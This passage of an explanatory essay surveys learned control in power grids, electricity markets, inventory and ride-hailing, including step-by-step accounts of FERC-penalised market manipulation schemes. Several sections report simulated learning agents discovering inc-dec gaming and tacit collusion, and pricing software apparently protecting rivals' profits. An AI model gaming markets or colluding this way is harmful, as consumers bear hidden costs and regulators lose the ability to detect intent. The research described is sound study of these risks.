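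Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. This figure comes from power-flow calculations, not from comparing live operation with and without the tool, and it does not measure how much money TenneT saved. The tool's first version covered nine substations, although *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports eight.

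TenneT also simplified the tool for its first deployment, because the full calculation was slow and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar plans every evening. The simplified version tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, and TenneT planned to update the list about once a month.

Newer software may remove the delay. The search by Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut makes random changes to layouts and keeps the promising ones, testing tens of thousands per second. It produces checked proposals in under 15 minutes, which fits into the 45 minutes German planners typically spend on this task by hand. Planners at two European grid operators were testing it in May 2026. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses TenneT's data and a simplified grid model to find every optimal plan for a full day.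 Learned controllers will have to compete with these methods.

Some researchers have also adapted learned agents to give advice. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an AlphaZero agent that works alongside a redispatch calculator. The system uses whichever of their two remedies lowers the highest line load more, and combines them if neither is enough. Operators can set a preference for either.

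Learning has gone further in voltage control. The Japanese company Chubu Electric has used a learned system in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023. Solar power had made the voltage there fluctuate more, so equipment had to switch more often, which threatened to raise maintenance costs. Engineers first calculated the best settings for a year of past conditions, then trained models to produce these settings directly from live data (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026, *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control*).

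This method avoids trial and error on the real grid, and the objective is explicit in the original calculation. According to the paper's summary, operators have achieved optimal voltage control with the models' help. The summary gives no figures for voltage, energy losses or equipment wear, so it shows that the system is in use but not how much difference it has made.

The Grid Mind project aimed to control grid voltage autonomously. Its agent chose voltage settings for all the generators at once. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the agent in tens of thousands of scenarios on a simulated grid with 14 buses, or connection points, and reported promising results.

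*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) later showed that this test was much easier than it appeared. The agent had learned just two sets of voltage settings, which worked in every scenario. Voltage on the test grid never fell too low, even at the highest demand, and three generators started with settings above the acceptable maximum. An engineer could have corrected those settings once, without a learned agent. The agent's success in this test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a real network such as the one in China's Jiangsu province.

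Elsewhere in China, engineers have tried a system that acts by itself, but only after a fault has cut off the power. China Daily (2025) reports that AI software at a substation in Shenzhen detects a fault, works out how to restore supply and switches to a backup source. In its first trial, it restored power 17 seconds after a simulated fault, which the local power company described as a 95% improvement over manual operation. If that means 95% less time, operators would have needed nearly six minutes. The trial measured the software's response time to one planned fault, so it doesn't show how often the software would choose the wrong action in a real one.

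## Electricity markets: when those being measured respond

Companies that buy and sell electricity know how the market pays them and can change their behaviour to earn more, whereas the laws of power flow stay the same however engineers use them. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to influence it. Gilbert and colleagues list this as the typical risk when several agents learn at once, but people were influencing electricity markets in this way long before they had learning agents.

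### Paying a factory for electricity it did not use

When demand is high, a grid operator may find it cheaper to pay customers to use less electricity than to pay another power station to start. Engineers call this demand response. A meter records how much a factory uses, but nobody can measure how much it would have used without the payment. The operator therefore estimates normal use from earlier days. This estimate is the baseline, and the payment is

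payment = price × (baseline − metered use).

The operator wants the factory to cut its metered use. But the factory earns as much by raising its baseline 1 MW as by cutting its use 1 MW, and raising the baseline may be much cheaper.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory normally uses 10 MW. The scheme covers 11 hours a day, and the operator sets the baseline from the factory's average use on five working days. The factory runs at 12 MW on those days and then goes back to 10 MW. The operator now pays it for a 2 MW cut that never happened. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the operator pays the same price for reductions, the sums are:

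- extra electricity on the baseline days: 2 × 11 × 5 × $80 = $8,800
- payment on each later day: 2 × 11 × $80 = $1,760

The factory recovers its costs in five days and collects $220,000 over 125 working days. An honest factory that switched off 2 MW of machinery would receive the same daily payment but lose production. More accurate meters would not help, because every reading in the example is correct.

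If the operator updated the baseline daily, with each new day counting for 10% of it, the false 2 MW would shrink to about 0.7 MW after ten ordinary days. But if the operator also counted days when a factory really cut its use, the baseline would fall and the factory would lose money for cooperating. New England's grid operator left out every day on which it had accepted a customer's offer, presumably for this reason. A customer could therefore keep its original baseline indefinitely by making an acceptable offer every day.

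### Two paper mills in Maine

Two paper mills took advantage of this rule in 2007 and 2008, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. Both had their own generators, and they raised their baselines by generating less and buying more from the grid, without using any more electricity.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) reports that Lincoln Paper and Tissue's mill raised its electricity purchases from about 16 MW to 19 MW shortly before 7 a.m. on each of the five baseline days, then lowered them again at 6 p.m. The scheme covered those hours. The extra electricity cost about $10,000. The mill then returned to its normal purchases and offered a reduction on almost every working day at the lowest permitted price. The operator nearly always accepted these offers.

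The operator paid $5,015 for the first day and $445,901 in total. Lincoln received about 85% of this, and the company that had enrolled it kept the rest. FERC found that the mill had never reduced its consumption, imposed a $5 million penalty, and ordered Lincoln to repay $379,016 plus interest. Lincoln denied intentionally creating a misleading baseline, according to a later FERC order.

Rumford Paper did the same on a larger scale. Richard Silkman, a consultant, proposed the plan. Senior managers repeatedly questioned whether it was legitimate, and he and his firm told them it was. The mill cut its own generation by 30 to 40 MW during the baseline period and expected to recover the $120,000 cost within a week. Consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) in the Rumford case.

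Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to repay $2.8 million and pay a $10 million penalty. Because the company was bankrupt, FERC accepted about $3 million for both, which left only $200,000 as a penalty. FERC also fined the consultancy $7.5 million and Silkman personally $1.25 million (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program*, 2013).

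People devised these schemes by reading the rules, without a learning algorithm. In early 2008, the grid operator proposed raising the minimum offer price. It would then accept offers less often, so baselines would update more often.

### Bids designed to collect side payments

A wholesale electricity market also uses an optimiser, which chooses the cheapest combination of offers that meets demand and stays within the physical limits of the power stations. But it uses the prices that companies submit, which may differ from their real costs.

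Power stations normally receive the market price. If the operator schedules one and the market price does not cover its bid, the operator adds a make-whole payment. This protects a company from losing money because it followed the operator's instructions. From 2010, traders at JP Morgan, a bank that controlled several old gas plants in California, designed bids to collect these payments. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) in the JP Morgan case explains their first strategy:

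1. The traders asked for about $90 per MWh for a plant's minimum output. This was twice its estimated cost, the most the rules allowed, while market prices averaged $30 to $35.
2. For output above the minimum, they bid −$30, which meant offering to pay the operator to take the electricity.
3. The low second bid made the whole offer look cheap, so the software scheduled the plant for the next day.
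4. On the day itself, the traders bid slightly above the market price, and the operator often turned the plant down to its minimum.
5. The operator then paid the full $90 for the minimum output, and the bank also kept its market revenue for the same electricity.

Suppose a plant offers its minimum output of 90 MW at $90 per MWh and another 120 MW at −$30 per MWh. Its average offer price is (90 × 90 − 120 × 30) / 210, or about $21 per MWh, which is below the market price. But if the plant runs only at its minimum, the operator never gets the cheap part of the offer.

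On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 from the market and spent $106,567 on fuel and other operating costs. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382.

FERC investigated 12 bidding strategies that traders used in California and the Midwest. Some took advantage of constraints meant to protect equipment. A power plant cannot stop instantly, so the market software allows it time to slow down. The traders bid low for the hours before midnight and then asked for $999 per MWh for the next two hours. The software had to keep the plants running while they slowed down, so the operator paid $999 per MWh when the market price was about $12.

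In Michigan, the traders waited until the operator had scheduled a plant for four hours, then raised the plant's minimum running time from four hours to 20. The plant would have collected about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but a human operator intervened.

The grid operators requested a series of urgent rule changes to block individual strategies. The traders started ten of the 12 strategies after FERC's investigation had begun, so closing one loophole at a time was not enough. FERC also has a general rule against fraud, because it considers it impossible to list every prohibited action. The cooling engineers had similar difficulty listing everything that could go wrong in a building, but nobody in the building was looking for gaps in their list.

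JP Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in profits. California's customers got back $124 million. The bank admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the grid operator's own market monitoring with detecting the bids.

### Getting scheduled in order to stand down

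European markets usually set one electricity price for a large zone without accounting for the limits of the power lines inside it. The resulting schedule may overload a line, and the grid operator must then pay for redispatch. According to Hirth and Schlecht in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, the law has often required power stations to take part, and operators have compensated them for their costs. Under a newer proposal, market-based redispatch, power stations would name their own prices.

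This can reward a company for making congestion worse. Suppose cheap power stations in the north of a zone already fill the line to the south. The most expensive northern plant that the line has room for costs €30 per MWh to run. A southern plant that costs €60 sets the price for the whole zone. An old northern plant costs €70, so it should not run. Its owner bids €20 anyway:

1. The market schedules 10 MW from the old plant, displacing 10 MW from the south, and pays its owner €60 per MWh.
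2. The line cannot carry the extra power, so the operator needs less generation in the north and more in the south.
3. The old plant's owner pays the operator €30 per MWh to be released from its promise to generate. The other northern plants would not offer more than this, because standing down would save them at most €30 in running costs.
4. The operator pays the southern plant €60 per MWh to replace the lost power.

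The owner keeps €30 per MWh, or €300 an hour, for generating nothing. The operator loses the same amount and passes it on to customers. The same power stations run as would have run if the old plant had never bid.

Economists call this inc-dec gaming, short for "increase-decrease". Under cost-based redispatch, the owner would have to hand back the €70 per MWh it saved by not running, leaving it with a €10 loss. It would lose the same amount if it misjudged the congestion and had to generate.

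Hirth and Schlecht found that the strategy can be profitable even under perfect competition, so breaking up large companies would not necessarily stop it. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, warns that the strategy can raise consumers' costs and increase the risk of power cuts. It also encourages investors to build power stations where there is already too much generation. Holmberg proposes changes to grid tariffs and market rules, among other remedies.

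### Learning agents find the same strategy

In simulations, learning agents trained only to maximise profit have discovered inc-dec gaming. Zobernig (2023) compared how a monopolist agent behaved under the two payment rules. The agent made most of its profit in the day-ahead market under cost-based redispatch, but under market-based redispatch it made most of its profit from redispatch, by adding to the congestion.

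*Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on a simulated network with six connection points. The agent found the same strategy that an established economic model had calculated to be the most profitable. It earned 99.8% of the model's profit, mostly from inc-dec gaming.

Gaming was harder for the agent in more complicated markets. When the researchers added two markets for reserve power, the agent earned much less unless they trained it in stages. Its profits then fell slightly when they let the grid operator use the same reserves for redispatch, because it became harder for the agent to learn which bids had been profitable.

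*Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten* (Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents that each had an incentive to sell as much as possible, although the day-ahead price would collapse if their combined offers met all demand. The agents still reached more than 90% of the best joint bid and shared the profit almost equally. The researchers nevertheless concluded that uncertainty and the difficulty of coordinating would noticeably weaken the returns from gaming. They think market-based redispatch could work well with suitable limits.

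Each of these agents earned the profit its owner wanted, so none of them hacked its reward. Electricity customers bore the cost, which the reward did not measure. A better reward would therefore require an owner willing to earn less, or new market rules that made the strategy unprofitable.

Learning agents could also complicate enforcement. FERC's rule against manipulation requires evidence about a company's state of mind. In the JP Morgan case, investigators had a spreadsheet that projected profits of $1.5 to $2 billion if the first strategy continued to work. A company whose agent found a similar strategy by trial and error might have no such document, and might not know what the agent was doing.

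### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Companies collude when they coordinate to avoid competing, usually to keep prices high. Collusion is tacit if they have no explicit agreement. Calvano and colleagues (2020) reported that pricing algorithms consistently learned through trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude.

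This can happen because undercutting a rival pays only for a short time. Suppose a company earns 10 in each round while everyone charges a high price. If it undercuts the others, it earns 15 once, but they respond by cutting their prices, and it earns 6 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, keeping the price high is worth more if

10 / (1 − γ) ≥ 15 + 6γ / (1 − γ),

which means that γ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. An agent that gives enough weight to future profit therefore has a reason not to undercut, provided it has learned that its rivals will retaliate.

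Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for this behaviour in a simulated market with four power stations. A separate agent, with γ = 0.99, controlled each station's bids. The researchers trained the agents in 18 versions of the market and chose three for closer study because they seemed most likely to involve collusion. They then ran three tests:

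- They forced one agent to pursue immediate profit. In two of the three markets, rivals temporarily lowered their bids, which reduced the agent's profit, and then raised them again.
- They retrained the agents with little memory and little concern for future profit. The retaliation disappeared in those two markets, but bids did not consistently fall.
- They let the agents take turns to maximise their immediate profit. In the same two markets, the agents gained at first but generally ended up worse off.

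The third market also had high prices but showed none of these signs. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to ordinary market power, because congested lines protected some power stations from competition. Market power also explains part of the high prices in the other two markets. A regulator therefore cannot identify collusion from prices alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to real markets. During training, the part of the software that evaluated each agent's bids could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share. Training also took 100,000 rounds, while demand, costs and the network stayed the same. At one auction an hour, that would take more than 11 years, and at one every five minutes, almost a year. Conditions also change for each agent as its rivals learn. *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement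 learning in electricity market simulation* (Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem. An agent that stops experimenting too early may keep its price high simply because it never discovered that undercutting would be more profitable.

Assad and colleagues studied real petrol stations and found that prices rose when competing stations adopted pricing algorithms. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) cites their study and provides similar evidence from a live electricity market.

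### Automated battery bidding in Australia

Large batteries in eastern and southern Australia buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, in auctions held every five minutes. Their owners mostly use software that forecasts prices and submits bids automatically. This software resembles predictive control more than trial-and-error learning. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity for which Eschenbaum could identify a provider.

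Batteries that used the same provider tended to change their bids together. This does not prove collusion, because software that uses the same forecasts will often make similar decisions. Eschenbaum therefore tested whose profits the bids seemed to serve. The test covered 12 Tesla and seven Fluence batteries between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., when batteries have most influence on prices:

1. Estimate what a battery's stored energy would be worth if its owner kept it for later.
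2. Find capacity that the battery offered at just above the market price, and so did not sell.
3. Lower the price of some of that capacity and recalculate the auction.
4. Compare the owner's gain with the effect on other companies' batteries that use the same software.

The bids make sense for a given weight λ on those other companies' profits if

change in owner's profit + λ × change in the others' profit ≤ 0.

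Suppose the owner could gain $100 by selling more, but this would lower the price and cost the others $125. An owner who cared only about its own profit would sell. Holding back makes sense only if λ is at least 0.8.

Eschenbaum estimated that λ was close to 1 when a provider controlled roughly 30 to 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. This means the batteries behaved as if the other companies' profits mattered about as much as their owners' own. There was no sign of this below 30%, and above 70% too few separate owners remained for a reliable test.

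In a further check, none of 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different providers explained the bids as well. Unmeasured costs are also an unlikely explanation, because they would have to be implausibly large. But the estimate depends on a model of what stored energy is worth, and Eschenbaum inferred the software's objective from its bids, without access to the code. The study does not show whether anyone designed the software to protect other customers' profits or this was an unintended result of how it works.

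The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars. This is small for a national market, but it could grow as companies install more batteries. The calculation assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same.

A reform in July 2025 gave the market more information about how much energy batteries had stored. Afterwards, the share of sampled cases in which changing a battery's energy bids could have gained it more than $1 fell from 21.7% to 8.8%, so the timing of battery sales seems to have improved. But bids from batteries with the same provider moved together more closely. Competition authorities usually measure concentration by counting owners, so they would miss this problem. When a battery held back in the cases Eschenbaum studied, 83% of the profit this protected went to companies other than its owner.

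## Inventory and vehicle dispatch: objectives that can be tested against past data

A shop can test a new ordering policy against records of what customers wanted last year, because customers rarely know how much stock the shop has ordered. Past bids in an electricity market are a less reliable test of new rules, since companies change their bids when the rules change. Ride-hailing companies also keep detailed records, but each match changes where drivers go next, so they rely more on live experiments.

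### How much to order

A retailer has to order stock before it knows how much customers will want. Excess stock ties up money and warehouse space. If the retailer runs out, it permanently loses most of the missed sales, since surveys suggest that only 15 to 23% of customers will wait for an out-of-stock product.

Suppose a shop sells calendars for $10 each and can order stock only once. Total demand is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 calendars, and unsold calendars are worthless.

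| Calendars ordered | Average sales | Average profit at a cost of $3 each | Average profit at a cost of $7 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | $70 | $30 |
| 20 | 18 | $120 | $40 |
| 30 | 24 | $150 | $30 |
| 40 | 28 | $160 | $0 |
| 50 | 30 | $150 | −$50 |

A shop with average demand for 30 calendars should order 40 if they are cheap and 20 if they are expensive. Economists call the choice of how many to order the newsvendor problem. Real retailers reorder regularly, deliveries take an uncertain number of weeks, and leftover stock affects the next order. The newsvendor formula handles these complications only roughly, so a learned policy may be able to improve on it.

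### Replaying past demand

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained such a policy at Amazon. The reward for each product and week is the cash that comes in minus the cash that goes out:

r = p × min(D, I) − c × a

Here p is the selling price, D is demand, I is the stock on hand, c is the unit cost and a is the number of units ordered. Overordering lowers the return because the retailer pays for the stock now, while any revenue from it comes later and is discounted.

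The method depends on one assumption, which is that the retailer's orders do not affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. The software can then replay a past week under any policy:

1. The new policy places its order.
2. Earlier orders that are due arrive and increase the stock.
3. The software subtracts that week's recorded demand, stopping at zero.
4. It calculates the reward and moves on to the next week.

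Stock levels do depend on the policy, so the software has to simulate them. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) divides the problem in the same way. Simulating stock levels is easy because ordering ten more units eventually puts ten more in the warehouse. The cooling engineers had no such rule for predicting the effect of untried settings.

Replay also needs relatively little data. Suppose engineers compare K policies on N products over T weeks, and weekly rewards vary within a range R. Madeka and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every policy's estimated return is at most

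T × R × √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N ).

Quadrupling the number of products halves the maximum error. In a general reinforcement-learning problem, the data needed can double with each extra time step. The proof of the inventory result assumes that products are independent, but a recession could reduce demand for thousands of them at once.

The designers also have to decide what leftover stock is worth when the replay ends. If it is worth nothing, the policy learns to order cautiously, and if the supplier buys it back at a high price, the policy learns to order too much.

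### Amazon's simulated and live results

Madeka and colleagues trained the policy on 104 weeks of data and tested it on a later 19 weeks, using a sample of 80,000 products. They measured each policy's reward as a percentage of what a hypothetical policy that knew the future would have earned. The newsvendor formula scored 65% and the learned policy scored 79%, a relative improvement of 21%. However, a version of the formula adjusted for delivery times scored 74%, so the learned policy earned only 7% more than the best conventional method.

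In a 26-week live test, 10,000 products were randomly divided between the learned policy and Amazon's existing system. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take six percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, gave slightly different figures for the same test and reported two more:

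| Live test | Reward | Stock held | Units ordered | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No clear change | −15.2% | +31.1% | No clear change |
| Second | +3.5% | +11.1% | −7.2% | +3.4% |
| Third | +2.7% | +3.3% | No clear change | +1.8% |

In the first test, the policy ordered far more units, but stock fell and sales did not rise. Many of the extra units presumably never arrived. In the original simulator, suppliers always delivered the full order, so Andaz and colleagues fitted a model of partial and split deliveries to past orders and added it to the simulator.

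In the new simulator, a policy trained there earned 18% more than the newsvendor formula, but in live operation it earned only about 3% more than the existing system. The existing system may have been a stronger baseline than the formula. Even so, replay was much better for predicting that the policy would help than for predicting the size of the gain.

In the second test, sales rose but so did the money tied up in stock, so a single measure may not settle whether to adopt a policy. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes how such trade-offs cause disagreements at Amazon. It also notes that a new buying policy takes weeks to affect revenue, because suppliers have to deliver the goods and customers buy them.

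### Where replay breaks down

Sales records do not show how much more customers would have bought after a product sold out. If a shop stocked 10 units and sold all 10, it might have sold 15 had it stocked more. A replay based on sales would count another five units as unsold, so the policy would learn to keep ordering too few.

Amazon can estimate the missing demand from visits to its product pages. If 5% of visits normally lead to a sale and a page receives 200 visits while the product is out of stock, the estimate is 10 missed sales. This assumes those visitors would have bought at the usual rate, but some visits may be from the same person checking again. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) treats demand as unknown whenever a product sells out, but it still has to assume that demand would have been the same if the retailer had stocked more. That may be wrong if customers stop visiting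 a shop that often runs out.

Prices can cause a similar problem. Madeka and colleagues treat Amazon's prices as outside the buying policy's control because Amazon matches its competitors' prices. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) specifies that this assumption holds only when the retailer is not also setting prices. If a retailer discounts surplus stock, a large order leads to a lower price and higher demand, so the old records no longer show what would have happened.

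Suppliers may also react to larger orders. Andaz and colleagues assume that the number of units a supplier can send does not depend on how many the retailer orders, but a supplier might expand production, or offer a bulk discount that the reward formula leaves out.

Replay becomes harder still when the policy decides where to put stock. In an example from *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025), a retailer keeps ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles, so it ships an order for four units from New York. If it had put five units in each city, it would have shipped the order from Los Angeles. The retailer's records contain no such shipment, so the simulator needs a model of how warehouses fill orders.

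*InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory policies, defines the mismatch between replay and deployment as the largest difference, for any policy, between its average gain in replay and its average gain in deployment. Before deployment, a retailer can measure only a policy's average gain in replay.

### Alibaba's stockout rate

The largest recent deployment is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that since October 2025 a learned policy has managed all the stock that the company itself sells on Tmall, its shopping site. This covers over 100,000 products and about 20 main warehouses.

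The textbook objective charges a set amount for each missed sale and each leftover unit. Alibaba found these amounts hard to set, partly because nobody can observe missed sales directly. It uses two proxies instead:

- stockout rate, the percentage of days that end with no stock left
- turnover time, the average stock divided by average daily sales

In one set of tests, the training objective gave a one-point fall in the stockout rate about the same weight as a two-day fall in turnover time. The stockout rate is easy to measure, but it counts a day when the company turns away one customer the same as a day when it turns away a thousand.

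The researchers also built some knowledge of inventory into the policy. The neural network sets a target for total stock, including deliveries on the way, and the software orders enough to reach it. The target is a weighted sum of past and forecast demand. In tests on past data, removing both features raised the stockout rate by 10 percentage points and turnover time by six days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly reports that general-purpose learning often does worse than specialised formulas on textbook inventory problems.

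In a 2024 pilot, turnover time fell by 9.5 days more for products under the new policy than for other imported products, and the stockout rate also improved. But Alibaba had chosen products with serious inventory problems, so some might have improved anyway.

The wider rollout in April 2025 left too few products for a live comparison, so Xie and colleagues simulated what the old policies would have done that month. Turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. They estimated the saving in capital costs at 13.3 million yuan a year. These figures depend on the same replay assumption as the training, so they are weaker evidence than Amazon's randomised tests.

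### The value of a driver's next location

Ride-hailing companies have to decide every few seconds which driver should collect which passenger. Choosing the nearest driver keeps that passenger's wait short, but the trip takes the driver to a place where the next fare may be easy or hard to find.

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how Lyft learns the value V of being in a given place at a given time, which is the amount a driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. and earns $300, and another starts there and earns $150, the estimate is $225. Leaving out cancellations, the score for a match is

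fare + γᵈ × V(destination) − V(current location),

where d is the length of the trip and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $110. A $20 trip leads to a suburb worth $100, and a $15 trip leads to an airport worth $130. Without discounting, the first trip scores 20 + 100 − 110 = 10 and the second scores 35, so the cheaper trip is better. The software chooses the combination of matches with the highest total score, then uses the results to update V, much as Q-learning updates its estimates.

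The Chinese company DiDi uses a similar method. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a system that matches drivers every two seconds and updates its location values every ten. They tested it in a simulator that used real data, but past requests are less reliable for testing a dispatch system than past demand is for testing a retailer's inventory system. Passengers may cancel if the new system sends a driver from further away, and drivers may refuse trips that the old system never offered them.

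### Why companies switch the whole city

A company could test a new matching algorithm on half its passengers, but both halves would compete for the same drivers. Suppose ten passengers request rides, eight drivers are free, and the new algorithm assigns drivers to its five passengers first. All five get a ride, compared with three of the other five. The algorithm seems to raise the success rate from 60% to 100%, but if everyone used it, eight of the ten would get a ride, the same number as without it. The test can also understate an improvement if the new algorithm spreads drivers around the city better, because passengers in both groups benefit.

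Companies therefore treat the whole city as one unit and switch the algorithm on and off. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) calls this a switchback experiment. Amazon could randomise by product because an order for one product usually has little effect on another. The cooling engineers also switched between controllers, but once a day.

Lyft alternated between two algorithms in most of its markets for several weeks in 2021. In a simplified version of its design, the company randomly chooses which algorithm runs first in each pair of time slots, then reverses the order the following week, so each algorithm runs on both a Monday morning and a Saturday night. Lyft discarded data from around each switch.

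Slot length involves a trade-off. *Policy Evaluation for Temporal and/or Spatial Dependent Experiments* (2022) finds that frequent switching is likely to give more precise estimates than alternating whole days. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) points out that results close together in time are correlated because they share the same weather and traffic. But drivers need time to spread out after a switch. Most of Lyft's measures took two to three hours to settle, so it needed slots of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour slots but only 42 four-hour ones, so the experiment had to run longer.

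During the test, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%, and passenger cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft used internal models to estimate that the change would add more than $30 million a year in revenue, and introduced the algorithm everywhere.

DiDi tested its system for two weeks in five cities, switching every three hours between it and an algorithm that accounted for only the immediate match. The table shows the changes relative to that algorithm.

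| City | Sample size | Driver income, simulated | Driver income, live | Completed share of requests, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 million | +4.3% | +2.0% | +0.3% |
| II | 6.1 million | +1.4% | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| IV | 1.0 million | – | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| V | 0.5 million | – | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| VI | 0.2 million | – | +0.1% | −1.1% |

Driver income rose by 1.3% on average, weighted by sample size. The system did worst in the two smallest cities, perhaps because drivers and passengers there were so sparse that choosing the best immediate match already worked well. The live tests used a limited version of the system, which may explain part of the gap between simulated and live results in City I.

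DiDi then deployed the system fully in one city in December 2021. A comparison with 36 nearby cities suggested an improvement of about 5.3%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues argue that switching underestimates long-term benefits. This is plausible, because if DiDi's markets settled as slowly as Lyft's, they would have spent most of each three-hour slot adjusting to the switch. But the 5.3% refers to an undisclosed mixture of measures, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.3%.

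### What the companies' objectives count

Lyft's learned values are based on drivers' earnings. DiDi also lets its designers subtract a penalty:

score = P × (w₁ × fare + w₂ × gain in location value − w₃ × penalty)

P is the probability that the trip will be completed, and the three terms are scaled from 0 to 1. In the simulations, the penalty was based on the distance to the passenger. The researchers searched for the weights that performed best on an overall objective, such as total driver income. The weight w₃ stayed below 0.01 in City I but rose from 0.22 to 0.55 over the day in City II, where passengers cancelled more often. With weights chosen this way, a long wait matters mainly because the passenger might cancel, so it counts less for someone with no other way home than for someone who can easily call a taxi.

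The objective can also disadvantage some neighbourhoods. In the airport example, the passenger going to the suburb offered a higher fare but scored lower, because drivers find less work there. When drivers are scarce, people travelling to such places may wait longer. DiDi averages its results over whole cities and Lyft averages across its markets, so either company's figures could improve while service to these neighbourhoods got worse. Total driver income can also rise while individual drivers earn less per hour.

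Lyft judged its algorithm on measures outside the reward, including cancellations and passenger ratings. The share of completed rides rated five stars rose by 1%, but that figure excludes passengers who never got a ride. The share of requests with no available driver covers those passengers, so it is a useful check on the ratings.

A shorter total wait can still make the service worse for some passengers. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, driver A is three minutes from the first passenger and driver B is two minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger appears, ten minutes from A and five from B. If the software has already sent B to the first passenger, A has to collect the second, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits, it can send A to the first passenger and B to the second, and the total is eight minutes. But the first passenger spends a minute not knowing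 whether a driver is coming, and the pickup then takes a minute longer.

*ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) reports that DiDi has deployed a system throughout its Brazilian market that decides which requests to hold back in this way, taking account of differences in how people experience the service. In large live experiments, the system improved both efficiency and the experience of passengers and drivers.

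## Delivery, driving and warehouse work: people inside the control loop

The dispatch software at Lyft and DiDi assigns drivers to trips, but a person still has to make each trip, and people can meet a tight target by taking risks. If a delivery platform sets a time limit that a careful rider cannot meet, riders may speed or run red lights, and the platform records an on-time delivery. It does not measure the extra risk to riders and pedestrians. When a cooling controller is set to a temperature that the plant cannot reach, by contrast, a sensor soon shows the failure.

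Platforms have a commercial reason to keep delivery targets tight. Mao (2019) found that on one platform in Hangzhou, China, a delivery that came ten minutes earlier was associated with about one more order a month from each customer. This is only a correlation, and people who live near restaurants may both get faster deliveries and order more. But a platform that used such data to optimise for repeat orders would still learn to favour faster deliveries.

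### A time limit that learns from speeding

Suppose a platform sets its time limit slightly below what riders recently achieved. Riders comply by speeding, their faster trips enter the records, and the next limit is lower. If each limit is 5% below the last, a 30-minute limit becomes

30 × 0.95ⁿ minutes

after n rounds, or about 18 minutes after ten. This illustrates the loop and does not describe any company's formula.

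Riding speed changes proportionally more than the time limit, because riders cannot speed up a kitchen or a lift. Each delivery in the table includes 12 minutes of waiting and a 4.5-kilometre ride.

| Rounds | Time limit | Time left for riding | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 km/h |
| 5 | 23.2 minutes | 11.2 minutes | 24 km/h |
| 10 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 45 km/h |

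The time limit falls by 40%, but the required speed triples. The platform's records show only that deliveries are getting faster. Unless the platform also tracks how people ride, it cannot tell whether a rider saved a minute by taking a better route or by running a red light.

A careful rider cannot stop the loop alone. If the platform averages the times of 100 riders and the careful one takes ten minutes longer, the average rises by only six seconds, and that rider is penalised for being late. The time limit would rise if everyone slowed down. The platform could also break the loop by calculating riding time from a safe speed instead of from past trips.

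The speeding is a strategic response to the limit and the crashes are displaced harm, and neither requires anyone to find a loophole.

### Shrinking limits in China

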